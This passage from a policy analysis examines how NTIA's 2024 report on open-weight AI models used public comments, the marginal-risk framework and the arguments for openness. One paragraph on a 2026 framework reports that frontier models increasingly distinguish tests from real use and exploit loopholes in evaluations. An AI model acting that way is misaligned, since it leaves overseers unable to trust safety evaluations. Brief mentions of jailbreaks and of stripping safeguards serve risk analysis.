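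The security and biosecurity institutes gave NTIA more mixed advice. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the risks from biologically capable open models "grave". It asked the government to prepare export controls on models in case they were needed, but did not ask the Commerce Department to impose them immediately. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, wrote that publishing weights can help safety research and expose flaws, and that structured access could provide many of the same benefits with less risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wanted more research into what open weights make possible. It added that many academics who build biological models lack the time and money to maintain an API instead of offering a download.

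Among the academics, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. So did the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which also wanted government agencies to fund such assessments and use them in procurement. Anthony Barrett, whom NTIA cites under his own name, was more cautious. He wanted developers to release models in stages and withhold the weights until they were confident enough that they could manage the risks.

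In the passages NTIA quotes from these comments, no one requests an immediate general ban on releasing weights. That may be because hardly anyone wanted one, or because of which passages NTIA chose. Its endnotes are not necessarily a fair sample of the docket.

Private individuals are the hardest group to describe. The best evidence about them is Aaronson and Moreno's finding that anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI, but it gives no numbers. Context Fund, a small organisation, was just as emphatic. Its *NTIA Open Weights Response*, which NTIA does not cite, claims strong evidence that open models are safer than closed ones, arguing that millions of people can inspect them and share the work of checking.

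NTIA also cites no comment from Anthropic, Amazon, Nvidia or Mistral. These companies may still have filed, since NTIA left most comments out of its notes. It did cite Anthropic's published safety policy as an example of how a developer might detect and reduce risks, and it used Mistral's models as examples. Neither reference shows whether the company took part in the consultation.

### The joint letter

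Mozilla (the non-profit behind the Firefox browser) and CDT drafted a letter that a group of civil society organisations sent to NTIA. The letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, is dated 25 March 2024, two days before the deadline. OSI signed it. Mozilla, CDT and OSI also each filed their own comment.

The signatories asked NTIA to assess marginal risk. They argued that open models lower the barrier for start-ups and small businesses from more diverse communities. They also expected research to move faster, because open models can be cheaper, easier to fine-tune and better suited to reproducible work. NTIA had already listed these benefits in its request for comment, so the letter was more useful for showing support than for adding new arguments.

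NTIA cites the letter in three endnotes. One cites it as an example of support for assessing marginal risk. In the other two, NTIA quotes the same sentence about scientific research, once in the chapter on society and once in the chapter on competition and innovation. NTIA describes the signatories as civil society organisations, so they were not the kind of mixed coalition that Dwidar found influential.

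### Counting the citations

NTIA's report has 286 endnotes, and 74 of them cite at least one public comment. The figures below are this reference's own count. A filer gets one point for each note that cites its comment, however many passages the note quotes. All citations count equally, including those that NTIA introduces with "see also" or "but see". The count excludes government submissions and anything that filers published elsewhere, and it treats the joint letter separately.

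On this rule NTIA makes 143 citations to 52 filers, plus the three citations of the joint letter. (The number of filers falls to 51 if a comment that NTIA attributes to Caleb Withers is the same as the one it attributes to the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. This seems likely.) NTIA therefore cited roughly one comment in six. These are the filers it cited in four or more notes:

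| Filer | Type | Notes citing it |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Civil liberties group | 12 |
| RAND | Security research institute | 9 |
| Hugging Face | Host of open models | 8 |
| Mozilla | Openness group | 6 |
| ACLU and partners | Civil rights groups | 6 |
| CSET | Security research institute | 5 |
| AI Policy and Governance Working Group | Academics and other experts | 5 |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Biosecurity institute | 5 |
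| Databricks | Open-weight developer | 4 |
| EleutherAI | Open-weight developer | 4 |
| GitHub | Code host | 4 |
| Google | Developer of closed and open models | 4 |
| IBM | Developer and supporter of open models | 4 |
| Intel | Chipmaker | 4 |
| Open Technology Institute | Openness group | 4 |
| Public Knowledge | Consumer group | 4 |

The eight most-cited filers account for 56 of the 143 citations, while 20 filers have only one each. Size and fame made little difference to how often the report cited a filer. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, probably the three companies with the most at stake, have two citations each.

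Sorting the filers into groups gives these totals:

| Group | Filers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties, openness and other advocacy groups | 9 | 39 |
| Open-weight developers and hosts | 7 | 28 |
| Security and biosecurity institutes | 5 | 21 |
| Investors, trade associations and industry bodies | 13 | 19 |
| Academics and named individuals | 5 | 13 |
| Other companies | 5 | 9 |
| Developers with closed leading models | 3 | 8 |
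| AI safety and governance groups | 5 | 6 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Google and Microsoft are in the closed group although both had released some weights, EleutherAI is grouped with companies although it is a non-profit, and Withers is counted separately from his probable employer. Moving any one of them would barely change the overall pattern. Companies and their associations, together with EleutherAI, received 64 citations, or 45 percent.

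Judging whether this amounts to a bias towards business, of the kind Yackee and Yackee found in rulemaking, requires knowing what share of the comments came from business. Forty-five percent of the citations would be a low figure if companies and their associations filed 60 percent of the comments, but a high one if they filed 20 percent.

The groups also differ in how often NTIA cited each comment. It cited the average advocacy group and the average security institute about four times each, and the average trade association about one and a half times. The AI safety and governance groups had the lowest average, with Partnership on AI cited twice and the other four once each.

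NTIA cited 24 of the 31 comments that OSI summarised, compared with about one in six of all comments in the docket. The seven it did not cite include those of Wikimedia, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. OSI had picked out well-known organisations, so the difference suggests that NTIA tended to cite established organisations. These organisations may also have written longer comments with more to quote.

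### Where in the report the citations fall

NTIA cited the comments unevenly. Of the 74 notes that cite comments, 27 are in the section on competition, innovation and research, where they make up half of all notes. In the section on public safety, which covers weapons and cyberattacks, only five of 49 notes cite a comment. For that section, NTIA relied more on published research, such as RAND's experiment on whether AI helps people plan biological attacks.

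This pattern makes some sense, because a start-up association knows more than NTIA does about what open models save its members, while few filers could run a bioweapons experiment in 30 days. The pattern also makes the totals a better guide to whom NTIA consulted on the economic benefits of openness than to whom it consulted on the gravest risks.

Only two of the 26 notes in the report's recommendations part cite a comment. One cites RAND on how structured access usually works, and the other cites CDT on the First Amendment. NTIA could still have taken its recommendations from the comments, but readers cannot tell from the notes whose advice it followed.

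The counting rule also hides the influence of published work. NTIA cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, in 15 notes, more than it cites any comment. Bommasani co-wrote that paper, but his group's comment appears in only three notes, so counting only citations of the comment would badly understate his importance to the report.

### Why a citation is not influence

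The Future of Life Institute appears once in the report's endnotes, in note 23. The note quotes eight filers in support of NTIA's statement that developers can release their models with varying levels of openness. The Institute wrote that supposedly open systems "lie across a spectrum of access", with different benefits and risks at each level. The note also quotes Google, Intel, SIIA and CCIA saying much the same.

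Nobody in the dispute denied this, and NTIA could have learned it from any of the eight or from either of the two 2023 papers it cites alongside them. On the evidence of this note, NTIA used the Institute's comment to support a definition that the Institute's opponents also accepted, so the citation alone doesn't show that NTIA engaged with the case for caution.

Note 79 is stranger, because NTIA cites a warning about the dangers of open weights to support a claim about their benefits. NTIA claims that accessible weights, along with data and source code, help regulators and independent researchers oversee AI. The note quotes a passage from Barrett's comment, which says that models with widely available weights "pose unique risks" because users can remove their safeguards fairly easily.

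The most likely explanation is a clerical error. The passage would fit well a little earlier in the report, where NTIA discusses people who fine-tune models without regard for safety. Similar mistakes appear elsewhere, and some of the notes look hastily assembled. Notes 273 to 279 are all off by one place, so a reference about genetic data is attached to a phrase about interactions between people and AI, and a reference about Facebook and privacy to the phrase about genetic data. None of those seven notes cites a comment, so the error does not affect the count. In note 89, a quotation from RAND breaks off mid-sentence.

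NTIA used Barrett's comment more sensibly in the other two notes that cite it. It quotes him on releasing models in stages, where the report describes that option, and on giving researchers protected access instead of publishing the weights. He gets three points in the count, although only two of the citations present his views where they are relevant to the argument.

Repetition also inflates the figures. The nine notes citing RAND contain only seven different passages, because NTIA quotes RAND's remarks on structured access through APIs and on competition twice each. Three of the nine notes are about the benefits of open weights and three are about structured access, so the total does not indicate which side of the debate RAND's comment helped.

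A comment may still have influenced the report without being cited. Stout wanted intervention to require solid evidence, and NTIA later concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions. The report doesn't cite him, but it does cite GitHub, BSA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had all asked for decisions based on evidence. NTIA may have found Stout's version persuasive and quoted someone else's, or it may have reached the view before reading any of them, and the endnotes are equally consistent with both.

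## How marginal risk became the report's test

Marginal risk, the extra risk that comes from making weights open, was the main organising idea of NTIA's report. NTIA based its recommendations on it and concluded that the evidence on marginal risk was too limited to justify restrictions. The idea is also useful for examining who influenced the agency, because academics had published it before the consultation opened and many filers then recommended it.

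Marginal risk is the additional harm people can do only because models are open, rather than all the harm they do with open models. Suppose criminals run 100 phishing campaigns a year before a developer releases a new open model and 103 a year afterward, and they use the model in 40 of the 103. The marginal risk is three campaigns, because criminals would have run the other 37 anyway with other tools.

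### The brief and the paper

In December 2023 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, the brief urged people to think about the marginal risk of open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) presented a method for doing this a few months later in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

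They meant the paper to reach NTIA. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, announced the paper the week after NTIA released its questions and pointed out that NTIA's report would influence US policy. A co-author wrote the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, which lists policymakers and competition regulators among the intended readers.

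The framework has six steps. Applied to telephone fraud with cloned voices, for example, they would run like this:

1. **Specify the threat.** "People could misuse voice cloning" is too vague to assess. "A fraudster copies someone's voice from a video and phones their parents to ask for money" can be assessed.
2. **Work out the existing risk without open models.** Fraudsters already impersonate relatives, and some closed services can clone voices.
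3. **Work out the existing defences.** Banks may delay unusual transfers, and families may call back on a known number.
4. **Give evidence of the marginal risk.** This means showing how much more fraud happens, or how much more of it succeeds, because anyone can download the model.
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** A bank's checks might cope with twice as many attempts, or they might not.
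6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** An analyst might be assuming, for instance, that closed services block most fraudsters.

A study can do one of these steps well and still reveal little about marginal risk. For example, it might show that an open model can produce a convincing voice, but not whether fraudsters could already produce one.

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to examine earlier work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They found the research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models relative to existing technology. Earlier studies had covered different subsets of the framework's steps and made different assumptions, which explained some of their disagreement. In some cases the framework helped explain why the marginal risk was low. But insufficient research leaves open the possibility of a large risk that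 nobody has measured properly. The position paper assessed other people's evidence, so it could not fill that gap.

### What NTIA took from the paper

NTIA cites the paper in 15 endnotes. Seven are in the section on competition, innovation and research, five are in the section on society, two concern cyberattacks, and one, note 30, concerns the choice of method. One of the society notes cites the paper only through a comment by The Future Society. NTIA therefore used the paper as a general reference on open models, including their economic benefits and limits, as well as a source on risk.

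NTIA borrows most clearly from the paper in the section on society, where it says that its assessment of risk is tied to a framework of marginal risk and quotes the paper's definition word for word. It adopts the paper's comparison but not its procedure. Although NTIA discusses existing tools, defences and uncertainty in various places, it does not apply the six steps in order to any risk.

NTIA may also have borrowed from Kapoor and colleagues without acknowledgement. Their paper lists five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, greater customisability, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and its inability to monitor use. NTIA's account of the effects of releasing weights covers the last four and does not cite the paper there. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone describing downloadable models would probably mention the same things. Partnership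 on AI made two of the points in its comment.

The notes to NTIA's recommendations do not cite the paper, but two of them cite *AI safety is not a model property*, an article by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the paper. NTIA cites the article where it advises the government to consider acting on the later steps that lead to a harm, rather than on the weights.

NTIA also knew of another way to frame the problem. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) examined whether other methods could achieve what people want from open release. They argued that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. NTIA's request for comment cited the paper in support of a benefit of openness. Its report cited the paper in four notes, three of them about safeguards and ways round them. If NTIA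 had organised the report around the paper's question, supporters of open release would have had to explain what it offered that supervised access could not. NTIA raises that question mostly in its endnotes.

### NTIA's three conditions

The Stanford brief had two comparisons. NTIA expanded them into three conditions and applied them to benefits as well as risks:

- **Greater than for closed models.** A risk that open and closed dual-use foundation models pose equally does not count as marginal.
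- **Greater than for other technology and smaller models.** The risk must exceed what people face from non-AI tools such as search engines, and from AI models that do not meet the dual-use definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- **Greater than for weights already released.** The risk must come from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download. NTIA said this mattered most for policies that restrict weights, since such policies can do little about copies already in circulation.

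The risk of fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent, meets the condition on closed models, for example. A user can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of the victim, while the provider of a closed model can more easily block requests for such images. Closed models can also produce them, however, and the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from one.

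Open image models pose a greater risk than older tools, because making a realistic fake with photo-editing software took considerable skill and a lot of time. But the models people were using were too small to meet the dual-use definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's examples, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the cut-off, and NTIA wrote that no text-to-image model with open weights had more than 10 billion. The condition is therefore not met, because there was no large open image model that could pose a greater risk than the small ones.

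The condition on weights already released is not met either, at least on the evidence NTIA had. Stable Diffusion and its altered versions were already in circulation, and a ban on releasing larger models would not have removed them. A future model would meet the condition only if it made the abuse substantially easier, more realistic or more common. NTIA expected the threat to grow as open models advanced but did not estimate by how much.

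By its own conditions, then, NTIA should have concluded that these images were a serious harm but not a marginal risk of dual-use foundation models. Instead it used the Stanford test's two comparisons and called them an "increase in marginal risk" over closed models and existing technologies. Later, in its case against restrictions, it pointed out that the models responsible were well below the size threshold. NTIA thus counted the harm when listing risks but gave it little weight when choosing a policy. Part of this is defensible, since NTIA had said that the comparison with released weights was mainly for judging restrictions, but it made no such exception for the comparison with smaller models.

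NTIA was about as loose in counting benefits. It cited Security-BERT, a model that detects cyber threats, as an example of open models helping defenders, but conceded in a note that the model was too small to qualify. A ban on future large models would leave Security-BERT in circulation, just as it would today's small image generators.

### The 17 filers in note 30

NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" that a framework of marginal risk and benefit was appropriate. In support, note 30 quotes 17 filers:

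| Type | Filers |
|---|---|
| Companies (5) | Databricks, GitHub, Holistic AI, Meta, Microsoft |
| Trade and industry bodies (4) | AI Healthcare Working Group, BSA, Consumer Technology Association, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Advocacy groups (4) | CDT, Mozilla, Open Technology Institute, Public Knowledge |
| Academics and other experts (2) | AI Policy and Governance Working Group, Bommasani and colleagues |
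| AI governance group (1) | Partnership on AI |
| Biosecurity institute (1) | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |

Nine of the 17 names in note 30 are companies or industry bodies, if the AI Healthcare Working Group counts as one. The note omits OpenAI, Google, RAND and Anthony Barrett, all of whom NTIA cites elsewhere, but their absence doesn't mean they objected. NTIA marks disagreement in other notes with "but see", and note 30 has no such entry, so either nobody objected to the test or NTIA did not record the objections.

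The quoted filers wanted different things from the test. Bommasani and colleagues, CDT and Meta described a method of comparison. Databricks had already concluded that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks. BSA wanted NTIA to consider specific policies only as people understood the marginal risk better. The Johns Hopkins center agreed that the comparison was important, but it also told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design tools could help someone design a weapon. It wanted export controls ready in case they were needed because it considered the risks grave. GitHub, by contrast, saw no case for restrictions on the available evidence.

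The quotations also support only half of NTIA's sentence. All 17 mention marginal risk, and some mention the benefits of open models, but none includes a request for NTIA to assess marginal *benefits*. That part of the framework must have come from comments that NTIA did not quote or from another source.

The agreement is also less independent than a list of 17 names suggests. AcaWiki's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a catalogue entry for the paper, names its 25 authors, and several had ties to filers in note 30:

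- Bommasani was one of the paper's two lead authors and filed a comment with colleagues.
- Kevin Bankston and Miranda Bogen worked at CDT.
- Peter Cihon worked at GitHub.
- Joelle Pineau worked at Meta.
- Victor Storchan worked at Mozilla's AI company.
- Alondra Nelson led the AI Policy and Governance Working Group.

Six of the 17 filers therefore had a direct link to the paper. The Johns Hopkins center credited Kapoor and colleagues by name in the passage NTIA quotes, and Microsoft owns GitHub. That leaves nine filers with no obvious connection, and any of them could have read the paper, which came out weeks before the deadline. (The joint letter that NTIA adds at the end of the note is not independent either, as CDT and Mozilla drafted it.)

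Given the shared authorship, fewer than 17 groups reached the idea separately, and the number could be quite small. This does not make the filers wrong or insincere. An author does not necessarily speak for an employer, and organisations may have joined the paper because they already agreed with it.

### What NTIA had "already learned"

The questions in the request for comment make the same two comparisons as the Stanford brief, though the request does not contain the word "marginal". NTIA had evidently seen the brief, since the Federal Register version of the request cites it once on transparency and once on degrees of openness. Neither citation appears beside the questions about comparative risk.

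By March 2024 Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, was using the term. CDO Magazine, a trade publication for data executives, reported that he told a panel discussion the agency had "already learned" to concentrate on the "marginal or differential risks and benefits" of open weights. He gave the same two baselines, widely available information and closed models. His remark dates from March, while the comment period was still open, because the magazine wrote that NTIA had launched its request the previous month and Davidson urged his audience to file by 27 March.

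NTIA had probably not received most of the comments in note 30 by then, though a few may have arrived, because organisations often file close to a deadline (the joint letter is dated 25 March). Those comments can't have been the main source of a lesson it had already learned. Davidson also mentioned benefits, the half of the framework that the quoted filers did not ask for.

He could have learned it from the brief, the new paper or a conversation. Those at the discussion included people from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, CDT, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and RAND, but the magazine does not report what they told him. The word "marginal" and the particular pair of baselines point towards Stanford. However, NTIA may already have known the underlying idea, because comparing a policy with what would happen without it is ordinary practice in government and economics.

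The four tests set out earlier show fairly clearly that the match between the comments and the report is weak evidence that the comments persuaded NTIA. Many filers explicitly asked for marginal risk, and NTIA cited them for it. But NTIA's questions already included the comparison, its head had endorsed it by name before the deadline, and no filer in the note opposed it. Suppose that by late March NTIA was 95 percent likely to use the test whatever the comments said, and that a persuasive comment would have made this certain. The match would then be only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely if a comment had persuaded the agency as it would be if none had. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that a comment had persuaded NTIA should raise that estimate to about 51 percent.

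The evidence of influence on NTIA is stronger for the academics' published work than for the comments. NTIA cited the brief before it had received any comments, and later quoted the paper's definition as its own. The comments probably made NTIA more confident in the test, and they allowed NTIA to say that industry, advocates and a biosecurity institute all accepted the test.

NTIA's conditions include smaller models in the comparison, which neither the brief's two baselines nor Davidson's do. The idea could well have come from CDT, which asked for it in its docket comment and was the filer NTIA cited most. However, the executive order's definition already had a size threshold, and the request asked whether NTIA should look at models outside that definition, so the agency had reason to think about small models before it read CDT's comment. None of the passages in note 30 includes the comparison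 with weights already released, which follows naturally from the fact that nobody can recall released weights.

### Objections to the test

A serious problem with marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a government would block any model that raised some risk by at least five units. Ten models that each add one unit would all pass, and together they would raise the risk by ten. NTIA builds this problem into its conditions by measuring future models against those already released. Closed models can also raise the baseline, because the release of a more dangerous closed model makes an open model of the same capability seem to add less risk than it would have before.

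The reply is that the comparison is correct for the decision at hand, because blocking the tenth model doesn't undo the first nine, and there is little to gain from blocking a model that adds almost no risk. NTIA also warned that releasing an unsafe system isn't wise just because others already exist, and said the government should manage the risks of both kinds of model.

This works for one release but not for a series, and government policy has to cover the series. A government could measure every model against a baseline from a fixed date, or it could limit total risk. NTIA's sample monitoring template comes close to limiting total risk. It covers how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials, neither of which depends on what the previous model could do. But NTIA also wrote that the government should consider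 intervening once marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits, a test whose baseline moves with each release.

Critics can also object that the test puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. A finding of insufficient evidence favors developers, who remain free to release model weights. NTIA made the burden explicit when it wrote that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk".

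Supporters of the test can answer that somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and that a government should have evidence before it stops people from publishing. NTIA also expected restrictions to slow research, including safety research, and perhaps to drive talent abroad. These are good reasons to ask for some evidence, but they don't settle how much. Wrongly allowing a model is harder to correct than wrongly delaying one, because a government can end a delay but can't get published weights back. If the possible harm is large enough, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence than a reversible decision would need. NTIA's three conditions specify what to compare, but not how sure the government must be.

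A third difficulty is that most research on what these models can do uses models that are already out. This research supplies a baseline, but it cannot measure what the release of a future model will add, so NTIA conceded that the evidence for a restriction might come too late. NTIA's answer was to test leading closed models, because it expected open ones to match them within months or years.

That answer helps only if evaluators compare risks rather than capabilities. An open model that later matches a closed model's dangerous ability adds no new capability, but it may add a great deal of risk, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can monitor how they use it. An evaluator who looked only at capability would dismiss the open model just when the early warning was supposed to be useful.

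Recent work has repaired some of these weaknesses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, keeps marginal risk as its starting point but reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. This was still true almost three years after the Stanford brief, which suggests that the shortage of evidence NTIA described would not end unless someone funded the right studies.

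The framework also argues that a comparison made at release cannot show how much harm a model will do later. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. If users can still jailbreak such a model, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards further. Tests before release have also become less reliable, because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The framework therefore proposes "delta evaluation triggers", which would prompt evaluators to repeat the comparison after release.

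Repeated comparison would have improved NTIA's test, which has no rule for when to revisit a model that has passed. Released weights cannot be recalled, so repeating the comparison would mainly help direct defences and inform decisions about the next release. The 2026 framework also reserves its most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed models. An open model that only matches them would get less scrutiny, although its users could remove safeguards that a closed developer can maintain.

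## What happened to the arguments for openness

NTIA said it would weigh the marginal benefits of open weights as well as the marginal risks. Supporters of openness argued that open weights help competition, research, auditing and American influence abroad, and that the First Amendment protects people who publish them. All five arguments appear in NTIA's report, mostly in a weaker form. NTIA had thought of several of them before anyone filed comments. The free speech argument is the one the comments most plausibly added, since NTIA had not asked about it.

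### Competition

Advanced AI models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, cost about $100 million to train. Books and television shows are similar, and NTIA pointed out that such markets tend to end up dominated by a few companies, because successful ones can afford to make better products and drive out their rivals. It estimated that Meta would spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024. The planned National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which would give researchers publicly funded computing power, had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

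If training is the main expense, giving away trained models should let more companies compete. Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA that open models stop a few gatekeepers from controlling who can use AI. Engine, which represents start-ups, said open models let small companies spend their money on what makes their products different. Intel expected open models to let start-ups build prototypes without huge amounts of capital.

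These arguments rest mostly on economic reasoning, but Chilson and Whitehair also described their own experience. Their employer, the Abundance Institute, was building tools on the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B. The model's low cost let the institute run more experiments per dollar donated, and the institute did not have to rely on an AI company whose policy positions it might oppose. Chilson and Whitehair also cited a Harvard Business School working paper, which estimated that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist.

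Other filers doubted that open weights would do much to increase competition in the most concentrated markets. Bommasani and colleagues expected more competition among companies that build products on models, but not in computing and specialised hardware. RAND wrote that open models might reduce concentration by sparing small companies the cost of training. It added that whether this would be enough depended on how open models compared with closed ones and on what large and small companies would pay to adapt and run them. The ACLU and its partners argued that open models could compete only if someone hosted them at scale, and that the big cloud companies might favour their own models.

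Mozilla supported openness but warned that large companies could capture the benefits. It cited *Open (For Business)* (2023), a paper by Widder, West and Whittaker, which NTIA also quoted directly in two places. The paper makes two points that matter here:

- Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, as training it does. Free weights therefore remove only some of the costs.
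- Some technology companies that once fought open source now use it to entrench themselves. They set the standards that others build on, and benefit from the unpaid work of outside contributors.

NTIA found a similar pattern in Alex Engler's account of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the free AI programming tools that Google and Facebook released. The companies can use the research that academics do with the tools, and students learn the tools before applying for jobs at the companies.

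NTIA mostly agreed with the supporters about downstream markets and with the doubters about upstream ones. In its report's chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, it expected open weights to bring more participants into the AI supply chain and perhaps to decentralise the market for applications, but thought them unlikely to change much among the companies that train the most advanced models. The agency also warned that open weights could make the market look more diverse than it was, while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

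NTIA's executive summary leaves out this distinction. It says that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers", without limiting the claim to applications, which is a stronger claim than the chapter supports. Axios' *Biden admin embraces open source models* (2024) listed start-ups and "bigger players like Meta and IBM" as the winners from the report. Meta is already a large company, so a policy could help it compete with OpenAI and still leave the market concentrated.

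In a related argument, Andreessen Horowitz and CDT warned about "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many services depend on a few models that one flaw or bias affects them all. NTIA agreed that open weights would give companies more models to choose from, but added a similar caveat that a sufficiently popular open model could create a monoculture of its own. It credited no filer for this point.

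The claim that openness helps small companies is weak evidence of the comments' influence, because NTIA had already listed this benefit in its request for them. The agency also kept its own wording. In April 2024 it wrote that open-weight models broaden the availability of AI tools "to small companies, researchers, nonprofits, and individuals", and it used the same sentence in its July fact sheet. In April NTIA followed that sentence by saying that the models might also increase the scale and likelihood of harms, but in July it followed it with advice to monitor the risks without restricting current models.

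The doubts are better evidence of influence, because filers disagreed and NTIA accepted points that weakened a case it was already inclined to make. Mozilla is a plausible source for the warning about capture, since it named the paper that NTIA quoted. But NTIA's two direct quotations from the paper go beyond what it quoted from Mozilla, so its staff had probably read the paper and may have known it before Mozilla filed. NTIA also cited the Harvard working paper for the economic value of open-source software, as Chilson and Whitehair had, but its staff could have found that paper independently.

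### Research

EleutherAI gave NTIA a particularly good example of research that depended on openness. Researchers at Google had studied memorisation, which is when a language model reproduces passages from its training data. Although Google had its own advanced models, the researchers wrote in an earlier version of their paper that some of this work would not have been possible without EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models and its training dataset, the Pile.

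But the example supports releasing data as much as releasing weights. It is much easier to find out whether a model has memorised a passage if you know whether the passage was in the training data, which someone with only the weights would have to guess.

Hugging Face argued more generally that scientists need access to the same model to check one another's results. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, said that open-weight models had been central to creating widely used tests such as GLUE and HELM. It also wanted evaluators to use open and closed models together, because either kind alone had limitations. CDT described researchers who had used the weights of Mistral 7B to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten.

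NTIA accepted that open weights let universities and non-profits contribute more to AI research. It added that researchers may also need training data and computing power, and that developers of open models usually lack the user feedback that helps closed developers improve theirs. It also mentioned a risk that reliance on free models would reduce the incentive to pay for expensive research.

The main objection is that research may not require public release. RAND and Anthony Barrett both told NTIA that developers could give researchers structured or protected access instead. NTIA quoted both in an endnote, where it conceded that there "may also be ways" to get similar benefits without releasing weights. It did not weigh this alternative in the main text of its research discussion.

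How well API access substitutes for open weights depends on the research. An API is usually enough to measure how often a model gives wrong answers, but researchers often need the weights to study its internal workings or what happens after users remove its safeguards. Even then, a developer could supply the weights to selected researchers under a contract, an option NTIA itself described elsewhere in the report.

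When a model is released publicly, nobody has to ask permission to use it. A developer that controls access can turn away a critic, or withdraw an old model so that nobody can repeat an experiment on it. If a model gave real help with building weapons, having to ask permission would be a minor burden compared with the danger. The case for requiring permission was weaker for the models of 2024, which NTIA believed offered no more help with such weapons than the internet did.

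In its recommendations, NTIA treated structured access partly as a substitute for open weights and partly as an addition to them. If the risks crossed its thresholds, the government could restrict the weights and set guidelines for who could use a model and how. NTIA cited RAND's comment on this point, but only to describe how structured access usually works. It also wanted the government to help independent researchers get access to certain closed models, and it suggested giving researchers structured access when a model might be risky but there was too little information to be sure. For that last suggestion, it cited a 2023 paper by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, not RAND's or Barrett's comment.

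The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta helped found, welcomed what the NTIA report said about scientific discovery and noted that it had made the same point in its own comment. NTIA does not cite that comment. The executive order had already directed the Commerce Department to consult on the benefits to research, including safety research, so the idea did not need to come from a filer.

The filers did supply examples. The remark by the Google researchers comes from an earlier draft of their paper, and NTIA quotes it through EleutherAI's comment, so NTIA's staff probably did not find it independently. This is good evidence that NTIA took an example from a comment, but it hardly shows that the example changed the agency's position.

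### Auditing

An auditor without the weights can only send a model prompts and study the answers, which is called black-box testing. With the weights, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings and see how it behaves after modification. CDT devoted several pages of its comment to this difference. IBM argued that without "deep access", including access to weights, evaluations would be much less effective.

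NTIA agreed, calling access to weights necessary for most useful testing but not enough for the most thorough kind. It expected outside audits to help developers fix their next models, check companies' safety claims, and warn the public about harms.

But auditors can have the weights without the public having them. NTIA wanted audits of certain closed models, and compulsory ones if appropriate. If those auditors got the access they needed, they could provide much of the benefit NTIA hoped to gain from open release. NTIA's test excludes benefits that open and closed models provide equally, so the marginal benefit of open release would then be fairly small.

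Supporters of openness can reply that closed developers seldom hand over their weights, and that auditors chosen by a company may miss things that others would find. NTIA illustrated community scrutiny with a report from the security company JFrog, which had examined malicious models on Hugging Face that contained a backdoor. The example supports both sides, because public hosting allowed outsiders to examine the files but also allowed attackers to distribute them.

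There is little sign that NTIA learned the value of audits from this docket. Its March 2024 report on AI accountability had already called independent audits and evaluations "central to any accountability structure". Under "Auditing and Accountability" in the open-weights report, NTIA cites only one comment, Barrett's passage about removing safeguards, which seems to be there by mistake. It quotes IBM and CDT on auditing in the chapter on competition and research. Those comments may still have strengthened NTIA's belief that auditors need weights in particular.

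### American influence

NTIA also argued that open American models could increase the influence of the United States. Building a national AI industry takes data centres, trained people and a lot of time and money. If capable American models are free, other countries may build on them rather than train their own, and more of the world's AI tools and skills will then develop around American technology. NTIA expected this to help the United States set global norms for AI, including ones that protect human rights. Developing countries might also use fewer models from "countries of concern", a government term for rivals such as China.

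NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, the chapter that makes this argument, also says open weights could improve cooperation with allies. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively support open models.

NTIA's three passages on geopolitical benefits share a single endnote, compared with seven for the geopolitical risks. That endnote quotes RAND on working with foreign partners to manage risks and the Connected Health Initiative on promoting risk-based AI policy abroad, but neither quotation is about open models spreading American influence.

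The argument also has a gap, because someone who downloads an American model can retrain it to reflect different values. A country could therefore adopt the technology without the norms. NTIA partly conceded this when it wrote that applications built on open weights would not necessarily preserve democratic values.

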